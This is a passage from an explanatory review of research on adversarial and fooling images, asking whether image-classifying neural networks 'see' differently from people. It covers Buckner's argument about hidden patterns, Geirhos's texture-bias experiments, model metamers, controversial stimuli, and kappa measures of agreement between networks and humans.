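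Buckner leaves open whether the patterns are artefacts or properties of the world that people lack the equipment to detect. Some animals, and a few people, have four kinds of colour receptor instead of three, and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that are invisible to everyone else. In an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he describes such patterns as possibly "real but available only to 'alien' perception and cognition".

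Nelson Goodman raised the philosophical puzzle behind this when he defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that was useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this justifies some trust in the features people notice, but doesn't show that all other features are bad guides. So a network isn't necessarily wrong to use a pattern that people can't see.

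Buckner suggests telling real patterns from artefacts by looking for features that turn up under many different methods. The transfer experiments showed that networks share some weaknesses, but this is only modest evidence that the patterns are real. Most of the networks had similar training and many of the same components, so they could share an artefact too. In Buckner's own example, early image generators produced pictures with a faint checkerboard, which researchers traced to one setting of the operation that enlarges an image. Generators with that setting would tend to produce the checkerboard, so finding it in many of them would not show that it was a real pattern.

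Buckner's account fits perturbed images best, because it relies on the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in them. Buckner reports Wallace's objection that the second network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment may have learned from information leaking out of the first, which had trained on correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only fragile features could have leaked, since the visible objects didn't match the labels. If so, there is reason to doubt the premise that the altered panda's new label is simply a mistake. The network would still see in an alien way, though in a different sense, because it would be using patterns that people don't use.

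The account can't cover every perturbed image, because some, such as Nakkiran's, show no sign of a predictive pattern for anyone to misinterpret.

The theory that networks use patterns hidden from people fits some fooling images better than others. Static made by following the gradient may well contain such patterns, though nobody has tested whether a network trained on it learns to classify photographs. But anyone can see the red stitching on the evolved "baseball" or the orange curve on the evolved "volcano", and the theory doesn't explain why the stitching is enough for a network to classify the image as a baseball with high confidence.

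Buckner also treats fragile features and features that people can't understand as the same thing. The two often go together, but people could recognise objects in the averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues, which suggests that people can understand some fragile features.

### Evidence that needs no attack

If networks process images differently from people, the difference should also appear in pictures that nobody designed to fool them. In a well-known experiment that Bowers and colleagues describe, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested shape against texture by giving the outline of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call this picture a cat. A network trained on ordinary photographs labelled it "elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence. "Cat" was not among its top three labels, which together accounted for 99.9 per cent of its confidence.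 Later studies found that networks differ from both children and adults in the same way.

This supports the inference that networks label images differently from people because they use different features, at least for fooling images. We would expect a network that depends heavily on texture to label a patch of stitching a baseball, or a patch of scales a lizard, even without the object's shape. The evidence is less relevant to perturbed images. The elephant skin is easy to see, and a preference for texture doesn't by itself explain why a change too faint to see can alter a label.

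The preference also depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues made a training set in which texture no longer indicated the class, so a network could succeed only by using shape. Networks trained on it called the picture a cat. Firestone adds that Hermann and colleagues produced a similar shift just by blurring training pictures or distorting their colours. He concludes that networks had been able to use shape all along but hadn't needed to.

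Two further experiments suggest a deeper difference between people and networks. In the first, Malhotra and colleagues taught both to sort invented figures by shape or by another clue, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other clues, while networks relied mainly on those clues. In the second, the researchers took a 50-layer network that had already learned to rely mainly on shape, froze 49 of its layers, and trained the remaining layer on the invented figures, but the network still used the other clues.

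The second experiment, by Baker and colleagues, used black silhouettes of objects such as a camel to examine what kind of shape information networks use. Making the outline jagged, which leaves the overall shape intact, greatly reduced the networks' accuracy. Rearranging the parts of the silhouette reduced it less. People showed the opposite pattern. A network biased toward shape may therefore be responding to short stretches of outline rather than to the whole camel. This agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues suspected from the repeated elements in their fooling images.

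Networks can also learn things from static that people can't. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on about a million images of random pixels, each randomly assigned to one of a thousand classes, and the networks memorised them. Bowers and colleagues suggest that networks may use this spare capacity to memorise when they identify ordinary pictures. Tsvetkov and colleagues reduced it by adding noise inside the network, limiting how strongly units could respond, and narrowing the path after the input, as the optic nerve does. The altered networks learned photographs much better than random noise, as people do, but were no better than unaltered networks at recognising degraded photographs.

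Training on noise can bring networks closer to people in another way. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (2021), Jang, McCormack and Tong tested how well people and networks recognise objects in noisy pictures. Standard networks did unusually badly when each pixel's noise was independent of its neighbours', and less badly when the noise formed larger blotches. Networks trained on noisy pictures matched people better, and predicted how much noise people could tolerate in individual images. This weakens the claim that the processing differs in kind, because changing the training data removed much of the difference.

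Most adversarial images bias the comparison between networks and people, because researchers design them to make a network fail and then observe that people don't. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte avoided this bias with "controversial stimuli", images designed so that two networks classify them differently. If one network classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, at least one of them must disagree with any person who picks a single digit. The researchers don't choose beforehand which network that will be, and people may disagree with both.

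When adversarially trained networks and ordinary ones disagreed, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained ones, so the premise that networks give labels people would not give is truer of some networks than of others. Anderson and colleagues favour such automatically chosen images because people are not good at inventing pictures that distinguish between several complicated models.

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from noise and adjusted it until one layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural image. If people also treat the two images as equivalent, they should be able to recognise the object in both.

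People often couldn't recognise metamers generated from late layers at all, whether the network was trained with or without labels. Metamers are stronger evidence than fooling images that networks process images differently from people. They show what a layer discards before any label is chosen, and the search for them doesn't aim for high confidence or an error. With a fooling image, the forced choice of a label may partly explain the result. Some changes to the networks made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but didn't close the gap between people and networks.

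Other networks often had trouble with the same images that people did. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network has its own set of differences that it ignores, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. This complicates the idea that all networks share one alien way of seeing. Evolved images that many networks label alike are better evidence of something general than an image that only one network recognizes, which is evidence about that network.

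### Do larger and newer networks come closer?

Much of this evidence comes from networks that researchers have since surpassed in accuracy. Whether better networks are also more human-like depends on how one measures it. One measure asks whether a network and a person make their mistakes on the same pictures. Two observers who are both right most of the time will often agree by luck, so researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

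$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here *c* is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. If each observer is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68 per cent of pictures (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 73.4 per cent instead, kappa is 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

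Bowers and colleagues report that kappa between people and various earlier networks was near zero. It was higher for networks trained on far more pictures, such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million. But for the ten leading networks on Brain-Score, kappa was only 0.17 on pictures reduced to their edges, which people can easily recognise. Larger networks were also more accurate on degraded pictures but still made different mistakes from people.

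*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), a commentary on their paper, finds that as networks grow larger and more accurate, they rely increasingly on strategies that differ from human ones. This can be compatible with the rise in kappa, because two systems may fail on more of the same pictures while using different features to get the others right. The commentary attributes this shift in strategies to training data and learning methods, and suggests that better ones could produce reliable models of human vision.

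*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a more recent study from 2026, found that models its images did not target agreed with people more often than chance. Their margin above chance was a little over half the margin for agreement between people. This would be hard to explain if people and networks had nothing in common, but the networks still agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with one another.

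Vision transformers are also vulnerable to both kinds of image, so the difference between these networks and human vision does not seem to come from the convolutional design alone.
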